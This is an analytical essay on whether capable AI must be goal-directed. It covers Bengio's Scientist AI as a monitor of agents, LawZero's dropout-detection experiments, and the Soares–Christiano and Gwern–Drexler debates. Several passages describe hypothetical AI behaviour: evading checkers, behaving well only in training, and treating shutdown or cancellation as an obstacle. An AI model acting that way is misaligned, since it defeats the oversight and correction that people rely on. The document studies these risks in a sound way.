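Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A program that estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat has no such preference, although it would acquire a slight one if its designers gave cats twice the weight of dogs. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would keep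 the intelligence, limit its actions to reporting probabilities, and have no preferences about outcomes.

The design has two parts. The first, the *world model*, proposes theories, which are sets of statements about causes and effects in ordinary or formal language. It weights them by Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L(T))

Here T is a theory, D is the data, and L(T) is the number of bits needed to write T. Shorter theories that fit the data better get more weight. Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the data are taken into account.

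The second part, the *inference machine*, answers questions by averaging over the theories. If X is the question and Y a possible answer, then

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

where the sum runs over all the theories. (This form assumes that the question itself gives no evidence about which theory is right.) Suppose two theories of how the body breaks down a drug are equally long and fit the data equally well. One gives a 60% chance of liver damage and the other 2%. The inference machine should report 31%. A network trained in the usual way might settle on the second theory and report 2%, which could be a disastrous mistake if the client was about to give the drug to volunteers.

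There are far too many theories to add up, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum. It trains on imaginary cases that the world model generates from the theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code even though playing well takes a large network. They expect more computing to bring the answers closer to the correct values without requiring more real data. But researchers have so far tried these methods only on fairly short theories in particular domains, and don't yet know whether they scale. Training might also miss a good theory, in which case the average would leave it out and the system could be overconfident. Bengio and colleagues would reduce this risk by giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed.

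Human writing contains many lies, boasts and threats, and a language model learns to continue such text. Scientist AI would instead learn from records of the form "someone wrote X". It would treat the truth of X and the writer's motives as possible causes of the writing, so it would try to explain a threat in the data rather than imitate it.

### Uses in science and as a check on agents

Bengio and colleagues expect scientists to use the system to choose experiments. A useful experiment is one that is likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. If H is a measure of that uncertainty, the expected gain from experiment e is

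G(e) = H(theories now) − expected H(theories after seeing the result of e)

Two equally likely theories of liver damage leave one bit of uncertainty. A test that must come out differently under each theory removes the whole bit, while a test with the same expected result under both removes none of it. A second network would suggest experiments, favouring those expected to remove a lot of uncertainty. People would run them and add the results to the data.

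This would cover much of the scientific reasoning in the drug programme. Somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, negotiate with the laboratory and choose when to give up on a target, although the system could forecast the results of each choice.

Scientist AI could also check the actions that agents propose. It would estimate the probability that an action would cause harm under any plausible reading of the safety rules, and if the estimate exceeded a limit, the action wouldn't go ahead. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the patch is installed, the predictor estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty, and other, partly independent controls operate alongside it. Bengio and colleagues say that the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could easily evade it. They would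 adapt existing language models in the short term and later train a predictor from scratch.

### Why its designers expect no goals

The main reason to expect Scientist AI to have no goals is that its training doesn't depend on how its answers affect the world. A system that learns by reinforcement can raise its reward by changing its surroundings, whereas training Scientist AI only adjusts a network's parameters to fit a fixed dataset. Each consistent question also has a single correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. A theory with a hidden agenda would also need extra bits to describe, so it would start with a lower probability.

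These are good reasons to think that the ideal calculation has no goals. But a trained network only approximates that calculation, and many different networks could approximate it about equally well. One of them might be right about nearly everything and wrong in exactly the cases where a mistake would be dangerous.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, has tried to address this gap. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires training to have a property called *consequence invariance*, which means that developers may not reward, penalise or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. They may not even choose between saved versions of a network by how well each did in use.

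Their central theorem concerns the chance of getting a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit even with a safety filter on its answers. They group all possible networks by their training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

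P(the trained predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The proof is short. Training can't raise the dangerous share of any group above C × R, so the share across all groups can't exceed C × R either. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either one directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, with 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If 1% of networks would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors often have a common cause. A network that had never learned that flattery can make people dependent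 would misjudge many of those moments, so R could be far larger than this figure.

Researchers can still use the theorem to decide what to look for. They could train networks from many random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, although finding none wouldn't prove it.

### What LawZero has tested

The case for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the safety argument rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the check on other AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*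 (November 2026).

LawZero has published experiments on a related problem, whether a language model can notice changes to its own internal processing. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight openly available models with between 8 and 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences, disturbed its internal signals while it processed one of them, and then asked it which one. The disturbance was either *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen signals to zero, or random noise. Guessing would give a score of 50%, but once the disturbance was strong enough, every model scored around 80% or better, and most reached 100%.

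In a control experiment, they disturbed one sentence and asked a simple question about content, such as which sentence was about animals. The models answered at least 95% correctly across the range of strengths used in the later experiments, so the models weren't just picking the disturbed sentence whatever the question. In another test, the models saw a single sentence and were asked whether it had been disturbed. With no disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths used, most answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise.

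Some developers use dropout in training and switch it off afterwards. A model that can detect dropout might be able to tell training from normal use, and behave well only in training. The experiment doesn't show any model doing this, and being able to detect dropout doesn't give a model a goal. But Fornasiere and colleagues tested successive versions of one model, Olmo, and found that it could already detect dropout at above-chance rates after its first stage of training, which only taught it to predict text. So leaving out reinforcement learning may not prevent a system from learning to recognise its own situation. The case for a pure predictor therefore has to depend on the system having no reason to use that ability.

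### Predictions that change what they predict

A published forecast can affect the event it is about. Suppose a predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 10%. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 99%. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would both be accurate, because each matches the probability of failure once people have read it. The predictor can't choose between them on accuracy alone, although the bank's survival may depend on the choice.

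Rewarding accuracy after publication would make matters worse. A common penalty for forecasts is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The average penalty here is about 0.33 for the 10% forecast and 0.06 for the 99% forecast, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Training on this penalty would favour the 99% forecast, which ruins the bank, though nobody had given the system any goal concerning banks. Bengio and colleagues recognise the general danger that a system trained to maximise its long-term accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable. Persistent goals could plausibly arise from prediction alone in this way, and consequence invariance forbids this sort of feedback.

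A 2025 proposal was to ask the system hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank is to fail if nobody ever sees the answer. That question has one answer because an unseen forecast cannot affect the outcome. A second copy of the system could then estimate whether publishing the answer would do harm. But a regulator who plans to publish a forecast needs to know what will happen after people read it, which the hypothetical question does not cover.

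The 2026 design allows for this. The predictor treats publishing q as an action and estimates f(q) for any q that somebody asks about, and each of these questions also has a single answer. A *scaffold*, which is ordinary software around the model, then chooses what to publish by explicit rules, such as preferring the accurate forecast that does less harm. As *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out, this moves the problem of multiple accurate forecasts from the predictor to the scaffold. This is an improvement because people can read and dispute a written rule much more easily than a tendency inside a network. But whoever writes the rule for a widely trusted predictor would have considerable power.

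Consequence invariance may also be difficult to maintain commercially. The design lets developers use the effects of old forecasts as ordinary data for a later predictor, but not to decide which predictor to keep. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would violate this condition without changing the training code.

### A predictor in a loop

Almost anyone could turn a good predictor into part of an agent. A program asks the predictor what a capable manager would do next to find the compound, carries out the answer, and includes the result in its next question. The predictor still only answers questions and remembers nothing, because the program keeps the record and takes the actions. The combination counts as wanting the compound under Soares's behavioural definition, whatever the predictor is like.

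Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could build an agent on top of the predictor, deliberately or by accident. They propose having another copy of the predictor check each question and answer for danger, and they say laws and treaties are also needed. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor.

Such a loop shows that supplying only a predictor doesn't prevent people from having agents. It is much weaker evidence that agents need persistent goals, because its goal is assigned in the scaffold, as a line of text that the client can read and replace.

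Long loops are harder to check than single answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk. If a check allows any action with less than a 0.1% chance of disaster, an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions just under that limit has about a 63% chance of causing one (1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63). A safe limit therefore has to apply to the whole programme, so the check must keep track of what the agent has already done.

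Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks systems of this kind are likely to become normal. Responding to Gwern's essay on why agents will outcompete tools, he accepted that people would build useful agents and that humans needn't approve every step. But he expected specialisation, with large static models supplying most of the intelligence and agents forming a thin layer on top. He argued that it is hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a model to predict a fixed body of data. He gave the example of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. By his account, 99.9% of the computing went into building the text predictor, which he called an "intelligence forklift", and a light adapter then turned it into a chatbot.

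If Barak is right, even a very capable agent may get most of its competence from a part that has no goals. This supports the view that competence and goals are separable, at least during development. Since GPT-3.5, however, developers have put a much larger share of computing into reinforcement learning, including training on long tasks. The share of computing is also a poor guide to the danger, because a small amount of further training can change what a model does with everything it has learned. If that training left the model with a persistent goal, the model could use all of its knowledge to pursue it.

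## The argument that success at long tasks amounts to having wants

Barak's proposal puts a thin layer of agency on top of a large model that has no goals. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that the two would stay separate on long and difficult tasks. He thinks that anything that reliably finishes such tasks will behave as though it wants the result, so developers who build the competence will also build the wanting. He made this argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* and developed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they expect that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default.

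Soares was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and who asked when the researchers who had predicted agents were going to change their minds. In 2023 the models were also bad at large engineering projects and at writing long series of novels, and Soares thought this was the same fact as their apparent lack of wants. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, explained the idea well in an otherwise critical review. Someone who worries about AI may find it reassuring that models don't try hard to reach distant goals, but an investor who hopes for an AI that can found and run a company sees this as a defect and pays people to fix it.

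### Why nobody can write the whole plan in advance

Soares had given part of his reasoning earlier, in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post about whether an oracle could safely supply a plan to cure cancer. He started from the premise that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to plan a long project fully in advance.

Suppose the drug programme needs twelve experiments, one after another, and each has ten possible outcomes. A written plan that covers every sequence of results would have a trillion (10^12) branches. At one second per branch, writing it would take about 32,000 years. A planner who waits for each result before choosing the next step makes only twelve decisions.

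The figure of a trillion is right only if every different history calls for a different response, which often isn't the case. If the right response after each experiment depends only on which of 50 conditions the programme is in, a table of 12 × 50 = 600 instructions would be enough. But this doesn't answer Soares's second reason, which is that a surprising result may not be on anybody's list of outcomes, and scientists may have to change their concepts before they know what it means. To put the right response in a table, somebody would have to do that thinking for every possible result instead of only the one that occurred.

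Soares therefore described a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan. "Do the experiment and work out what it shows" is a very short instruction, but it only works if whoever follows it can do science. He compared this to chess, where no oracle could print a winning list of moves before the game. Some readers wondered whether a perfect book of chess principles might let a beginner beat the former world champion Magnus Carlsen. Perhaps it could, but the beginner would still have to notice which principles applied and decide what to do when two of them conflicted, and a shorter book would leave more of this thinking to the beginner.

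He concluded that an oracle faced with a hard enough task could respond in only four ways. It could fail to find a plan, run out of time and memory, recommend running a reasoner as events unfold, or ask for each new observation and suggest one step at a time. The first two responses are useless. With either of the last two, people have to worry about whatever does the reasoning along the way.

Soares allowed that curing cancer might not be this hard, because an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough. Testing 5,000 compounds against one protein is that kind of work. The argument is more convincing for the rest of the drug programme, such as deciding what to do when the best compound fails in animals.

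### From obstacles to wants

The next step is that a long task needs a system that keeps getting past obstacles. Suppose the programme meets 30 serious problems, each of which would end it if unsolved. If the system solves each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finishes about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). At 0.98, it finishes about 55% of the time. To finish nine times out of ten, it must solve each problem with a probability of about 0.9965. A system that gives up easily, or turns to something else after a setback, has almost no chance of finishing.

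Soares argues that the way to succeed at long tasks is probably to become a general remover of obstacles, which he calls wrenches. Such a system, he says, returns to the same target after every surprise, and so wants it in his behaviourist sense. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goals.

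Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and it should increase with the number and variety of obstacles a system can get past. There is some evidence that adaptability and success go together in AI systems. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a correlation of 0.95 between scores on a simple test of adaptability and scores on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering. This supports the step from adjusting to succeeding, but it doesn't show where the target comes from, because a system can adapt very well in pursuit of a target that someone else has set.

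### Why training might make AIs more driven

In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why processes that select for success keep producing this behaviour. *The Road to Wanting* begins with a thermostat, which keeps a house between 70 and 74°F in many kinds of weather. It can't learn, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater for ever.

A digger wasp does somewhat better. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares think this second wasp's behaviour looks more purposeful because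 she dropped a method that wasn't working. A beaver can probably go further, trying to stop a leak in whatever way works and looking for different twigs if the first ones break.

Their last example is a driver, who can make only one journey from a memorised list of turns but can plan a route between any two points after learning the street map. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection rewarded each small step from fixed routines towards maps and plans, and that training will reward the same steps in AI. They claim in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that AIs tend to become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Longer tasks require more initiative, and they cite measurements by the research organisation METR that show exponential growth in the length of tasks AIs can complete.

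*Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* argues that training AIs to be passive would conflict with making them useful. When AIs have acted a little lazily, their developers have retrained them to push harder, and a task like developing a medical cure takes a great deal of initiative. Yudkowsky and Soares think a tendency to do useful work is difficult to separate from a tendency to persevere, especially for harder tasks. They also point out that many apparently lazy people eagerly grab resources in a board game, and might do the same in life if it were as easy.

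This plausibly explains why AIs become more persistent during a task. The comparison with lazy people is weaker, because it assumes that the AI already has unsatisfied wants and lacks only the means to act on them. The driver example also fits poorly with the view that competence brings its own goals. Learning the map, instead of memorising a list that leads to only one place, makes the driver better at reaching every destination without making them more attached to any of them.

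Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in theory act only as an extension of its user's will, though they think it would be delicate and difficult to build. So their claim about persistent goals is mainly about training, even though long tasks and goal-directed behaviour are linked almost by definition.

### Where the wanting lies

A client could run the twelve experiments by giving the same prompt to a fresh copy of an ordinary language model after each result. This is the kind of loop that turns a predictor into an agent. By Soares's definition, something in this arrangement wants the compound, though it isn't obvious what.

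The loop fits the definition best because it brings the work back to the same target. The model fits less well, because if the client sends it the same records and asks for the cheapest way to close the programme, it will plan that instead, with no sign of reluctance. The person who wrote the prompt wants the compound in the everyday sense, but may also decide in month six that the money would do more good elsewhere.

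Yudkowsky and Soares themselves insist on separating such levels. IBM's engineers built Deep Blue because they wanted scientific fame, promotion and progress in their field, while Deep Blue searched through chess moves. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be confused to think Deep Blue wanted its engineers to become famous. It would be a similar mistake to assume each copy of the model wants the client to have a drug.

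Using fresh copies protects the client less than it might seem to, though, because all the copies have the same parameters. If training had left the model with a preference for plans that buy more computing power, all twelve copies would have that preference, and their recommendations could together advance it without any copy remembering the others. So although the arrangement shows that a long task doesn't require one continuous mind that holds on to the goal, the model may still have a goal of its own.

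One participant in the discussion of Soares's post compared such loops to companies, which can carry out long plans through employees who are mostly trying to satisfy their managers. Another replied that this only moves the wanting up the hierarchy, since the managers want to satisfy their own bosses. That is true, but the employees' wants can still be short-term. Developers could try to get the same effect in training. For a six-month project, a person could rate each hour of the AI's work by how promising it looked, without waiting for the outcome. An AI trained this way might learn to want a good rating for the hour and have no reason to care about the sixth month. It might also do worse than an AI trained on final results, because people misjudge what will help, but training on results that take six months to arrive would be very expensive.

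### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano objects that a system can be good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. To test whether it wants X, he would ask it the same question about Y. A system that still steered towards X would want X in a sense that matters for AI risk, while one that gave equally good advice about Y would only be good at working out which actions lead to which results.

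Christiano said that language-model agents already met Soares's definition. When people ask them to achieve something, they suggest ways around obstacles, and nobody disputes this. But arguments about AI risk rely heavily on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. People can change a want that comes from a prompt, and can test it by trying a thousand prompts and seeing what the system does with each.

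He thought that the argument for danger combined two claims:

1. If people use an AI to complete a long task, the whole system by definition wanted to complete it.
2. If an AI wants something, it will undermine people's tests and safety measures.

The first claim is true if an instruction to find the compound counts as a want. The second is plausible only for a want that people can't remove with a new instruction. Unless "want" means the same thing in both claims, together they don't show that any AI capable of long tasks will resist control. Christiano called combining the claims a "sleight of hand".

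He also thought Soares's theory was doing badly as a prediction. AI systems were completing longer and longer tasks, which he saw as evidence that long tasks don't require wants of the worrying kind. He asked Soares to name a task that no AI could do without such wants. He said foreshadowing in a novel was a poor example, since a writer can decide what will happen and then add the hints. He suspected Soares would choose something like going to the Moon, and would still be writing such posts when AI had made research ten times faster.

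A defender of Soares replied with a test Soares had proposed elsewhere. Developers would train a model only on writing from before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do, to see whether it could arrive at later researchers' ideas about indirect ways of specifying good goals. This would be a good test of originality, but a model could pass it without wanting anything beyond the answer. Another commenter predicted that AIs would be able to write books with foreshadowing without having goals that carried over between situations. Others reasonably objected that nobody knew how to measure whether an AI had such goals. Finished books wouldn't settle this, because testing for persistent goals requires varying the instructions and looking for what stays the same.

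Christiano didn't think worrying wants were unlikely. He expected a system that gets high reward in many different contexts to be particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that had consistently accompanied reward in training. He expected this tendency to grow as models became more competent, but saw no special connection with the length of their tasks. He thought a model trained on a million varied short tasks could be more worrying than one trained on a few long ones.

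### Whether the loop or the model could still be dangerous

One defender of Soares replied that Christiano was objecting to a claim Soares hadn't made. The post's title says that ability at long tasks goes with wanting, not that the wanting is hidden or uncontrollable. The defender preferred to settle whether capable systems will want things before asking whether people will be able to see and change what they want. He agreed that an AI which wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but doubted that this would last if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning.

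Christiano answered that, in that case, it would be clearer to say that existing agents already want things, that they will become more competent, and that this would be increasingly frightening if their wants conflicted with people's. The defender said he usually explained the problem in almost exactly those words. Much of their disagreement was therefore about emphasis, although Christiano doubted that Soares meant anything so modest.

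A different reply is that the loop as a whole may be dangerous even if the model inside it has no goals, because people who want results will keep making the loop better at removing obstacles. In the drug programme, the client might give the loop a budget to avoid delays, then authority to sign contracts, and later permission to restart itself after a crash. Eventually it might be hard to stop, even though nobody had trained a network to have goals about the outside world. The commenter who described this path thought there were strong forces against it and many ways to leave it.

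This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a harmless model guarantees a harmless system, but it does less to weaken Christiano's point about control. The client can still edit the loop's goal as long as the loop leaves the client access to the file. The danger lies in the authority people have given the loop, so they can reduce the danger by taking some of that authority back before the loop can stop them.

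A system that is good at answering hard and varied questions might also have goals besides answering them. A person who replies to Christiano on a forum has some further reason, such as enjoying the debate or wanting to influence the field. One commenter inferred that a sufficiently good AI would probably have further goals too, and that "answer questions" was unlikely to be the main one. If this is right, changing the prompt won't change what the AI ultimately wants, and Christiano's test may not detect those further goals, because the AI could give excellent advice about both X and Y in order to serve them.

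The inference relies on a comparison with people, who had goals long before anybody asked them questions. An AI learns to answer questions in training, and the two sides disagree about whether it also picks up other goals along the way. Another commenter raised a more direct concern, that an oracle able to design a fusion power plant must foresee obstacles and revise its design to avoid them, so it may do much the same thinking as an agent without carrying out the plan. This is a good reason to expect an oracle to contain a powerful planner, but it doesn't settle whether the planner has any goal when nobody has given it a question.

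### Being able to pursue a goal and having one

Another reply to Soares distinguishes the ability to pursue goals from having a goal. Optimisation can be a useful subroutine that a system calls when needed, without being the outermost loop that governs everything the system does. People can pursue almost any goal for almost any length of time, but their whole lives needn't serve a single objective. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler gives the similar example of a system trained to win a game, which hasn't been trained to want to play often, or at all.

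Human goals provide some support for both sides. One participant compared many of her wants to a business that makes apple pies, which forms when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without trying to protect itself. Another person replied that the owner of the business probably wants money, status and a secure family, and that those goals persist. So temporary goals are common in people, but they usually serve more lasting ones. This may be because evolution gave people the lasting ones first.

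In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the word "goal" covers two different things. Evolved creatures, he says, have fixed drives that apply in every context and include a deep impulse towards self-preservation, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context. The distinction is useful, but he goes too far when he says that these systems want nothing beyond what people programmed into them. Developers don't program a language model's parameters line by line, so they can't rule out a lasting preference just because they never wrote one. A reader objected that agents already pursue goals for about an hour, and that this length doubles roughly every seven months. An assigned goal becomes more consequential when an agent pursues it for longer, but even a goal that lasts for a year can come from the prompt.

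Soares uses evolution to explain where an AI's other goals might come from. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Pursuing those wants led to descendants in the ancestral environment, but birth control has since weakened the link. Similarly, he expects training an AI on one target to give it a mix of wants that only correlated with that target during training. When such an AI is working on harder tasks and its makers try to shut it down, he argues, it will treat them as one more obstacle, or in his words "just another wrench".

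Even an AI with unintended wants need not go this far. Grace points out that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. Byrnes suggests that an AI, like a person, might want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that integrity might win when the two conflict. He also suggests that an AI might be built so that its perseverance never makes treachery look attractive, though he is sceptical about how practical one approach of this kind would be. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that strange drives in powerful systems are a real concern. He worries less than they do, mainly because he thinks developers don't need to build AIs whose long-term aims would be safe under extremely strong optimisation.

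The part of Soares's argument that survives these objections is still substantial. When a task is long and full of surprises, something has to keep choosing actions that lead towards the result, and it will look goal-directed while it does so. In symbols, with T for a task and G for a goal,

for every T, there is a G that the system pursues while doing T.

A persistent goal requires the stronger claim that

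there is a G that the system pursues while doing every T.

A system can pursue whatever goal it receives without having one goal that persists under every instruction, just as everyone can have a mother without one woman being the mother of everyone. To conclude that the system has such a goal, Soares needs the further premise that training it to pursue whatever goal it receives also gives it a goal that no instruction can remove.

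The difference would show if the client cancelled the drug programme in month six. A system with only an assigned goal would treat the cancellation as a new instruction and use its skill at overcoming obstacles to close the laboratory properly. A system with a persistent goal that required the laboratory would treat the cancellation as an obstacle. Both systems could have done equally well for the first five months. What a system treats as an obstacle depends on what it learned in training, not on how good it is at overcoming obstacles.

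## The argument that agents will outcompete tools

Systems without goals of their own might be possible but rare, because people who use agents could outdo people who don't. Gwern Branwen makes this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. By tools he means systems that only classify, predict or advise, while a person approves and carries out every action. He argues that agents will be both worth more to their users and more intelligent than tools. If he is right about intelligence, people who give up agents for safety will also get worse advice.

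### The cost of waiting for people

The economic half of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an AI works on a program for ten hours and a person then reviews it for one hour. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes six minutes, but the whole job becomes only ten times faster, going from 11 hours to 1.1, and the review takes up about 91% of that time. Making the AI another ten times faster would save about five minutes, while dropping the review would save an hour.

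Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If human oversight causes half the delay in a firm's decisions, the firm can at most double its speed while keeping that oversight.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. The human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

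But Amdahl's law applies to every slow step, and the steps that need people are often not the slowest. In the two-year drug programme, suppose approvals take 150 days, experiments on cells and animals take 400, and planning and analysis take 180. An AI that plans 100 times faster cuts the total from 730 days to about 552. Letting it act without approval cuts the total further, to about 402. That makes the programme about 1.4 times as fast, whereas dropping the review of the computer program made that job 11 times as fast. The pressure to remove people should therefore be strongest where all the work happens on computers, and weaker where the work has to wait for physical experiments.

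Clients can also review a random sample of the programs. Checking one in ten cuts the average time per job from 1.1 hours to 0.2. This works well when the client can fix mistakes later, but badly when a single mistake would be disastrous.

### Why choosing might make a system more intelligent

The other half of the argument is that a system learns more when it can choose what to learn from. A classifier that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will improve faster if it can select more photographs of cats.

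A system that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose a scientist wants to find the lowest toxic dose of a compound among 1,000 evenly spaced doses. If every higher dose is also toxic and the tests make no errors, a system that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs only ten tests, because 2^10 is 1,024. A random list of doses drawn up beforehand would have to include nearly all of them to guarantee an exact answer. Gwern cites a general result of this kind for a simple problem, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

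He finds similar choices at every level of an AI system. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. Training software can choose the next examples, and other software can choose the network's design. A system can also choose experiments in the outside world. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which led it to positions that had never occurred in those games. A robot arm needs to experiment even more, because a set of random arm movements would probably include no successful grips.

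Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing to train, and he calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". He expects their advantage over tools to grow as computers improve and tasks get harder. Developers' growing use of reinforcement learning since then fits that prediction.

However, the argument counts very different things as actions. Gwern treats a translation network's choice to give one word more weight than another as a kind of agency, but the network can do this without being able to send an email. The system that chooses doses could print each one and wait for a scientist, which would add ten short delays. AlphaGo explored simulated games. Most of these examples are good evidence that an intelligent system makes many choices while it learns and computes, but much weaker evidence that it needs freedom to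 act on the world. Real experience matters most when no dataset or simulation contains the answer, such as how customers will respond to a new product. Even then, many bounded services could collect the experience and a developer could train the next version on it, as Drexler proposes for self-driving cars.

### The proof that agents can't do worse

Gwern also gives a short proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and then it works as a tool. So every tool is also a possible agent. If T is the set of tools, A is the set of agents and V(x) is the value of what system x achieves, then

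T ⊆ A, and therefore max V(x) over A ≥ max V(x) over T.

Where actions don't help, the best agent does as well as the best tool, and where they do help it can do better.

The inequality is correct, but it compares only the best possible member of each set. The best novel of any length is at least as good as the best novel under 300 pages, but that is no reason to expect a particular long novel to be better than a particular short one. Developers have to choose among systems they know how to build and can afford.

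Gwern says that the proof assumes enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses. These are strong assumptions when mistakes are rare and serious. Suppose that acting without approval saves two days in each of the drug programme's 75 rounds of tests, but that in one round out of 100 the agent makes a mistake that a scientist would have caught, which delays the programme by 300 days. Over the whole programme, the agent saves 150 days and loses 225 on average. To beat the tool, it would have to learn which rounds are dangerous, but one programme would give it, on average, less than one mistake to learn from.

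A client may also value a system because it can't act. A hospital might want a program with no connection to its drug pumps, so that nobody has to trust the program to leave them alone. An agent that could control the pumps but never does would achieve the same results without giving the same assurance, and V measures only the results.

The proof neither assumes nor establishes that agents have persistent goals. The set of agents includes those that drop a goal as soon as someone changes the instruction, and the best agent may well be one of them.

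### Services that act

Gwern argues against the kind of tool that Karnofsky proposed. The argument is much weaker against Drexler's proposal, because Drexler's services include agents, such as the laboratory service in the drug programme. Amdahl's law gives the client a reason to let that service act, but not to remove its budget or deadline.

Separate services can also do much of the optimising that Gwern expects agents to do for themselves. He imagines a company that lets users upload examples and a measure of how much each error matters to them. A network running on a large cluster uses what it learned from thousands of earlier jobs to search for the best network design for the user, and the finished network then handles the user's data. This is very close to Drexler's idea of a development service. The user's network benefits from the search without doing any of it itself. A single system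 might still beat the separate services if the work doesn't divide well, which is another objection to Drexler's model.

### Whether leaders would hand over strategy

In section 27 of his report, Drexler accepts that competition will push people to give AI direct control of what he calls tactical decisions, where speed is critical, as in missile guidance and financial trading. Strategic decisions are less urgent, have higher stakes and often involve disagreement about what would count as success. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, so people can use its ability and still make the choice themselves. American officials, for example, have planned and revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it allows for very fast counterstrikes. In an emergency, a leader could glance at a list of good options and pick one by instinct. Drexler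 expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because giving it up would bring them growing risks and little eventual benefit.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the report with Drexler, is less confident. In *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services), he argues that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on the way another AI carries it out. He expects that the separate AIs would then merge into one system that decides and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Ngo also expects unified agents to eventually overtake collections of services, because the agents would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves.

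Which of them is right may depend on how fast the rest of the work gets done. Suppose a chief executive spends one week of a two-year project on strategic choices. Removing the chief executive would save only about 1% of the time. But if AI makes the rest of the project 100 times faster, the rest also takes about a week, and the chief executive's week is about half of the total. A rival without a chief executive would finish in about half the time. Drexler's list of options would shorten the delay, but a person who picks by instinct from options that all look excellent isn't contributing much.

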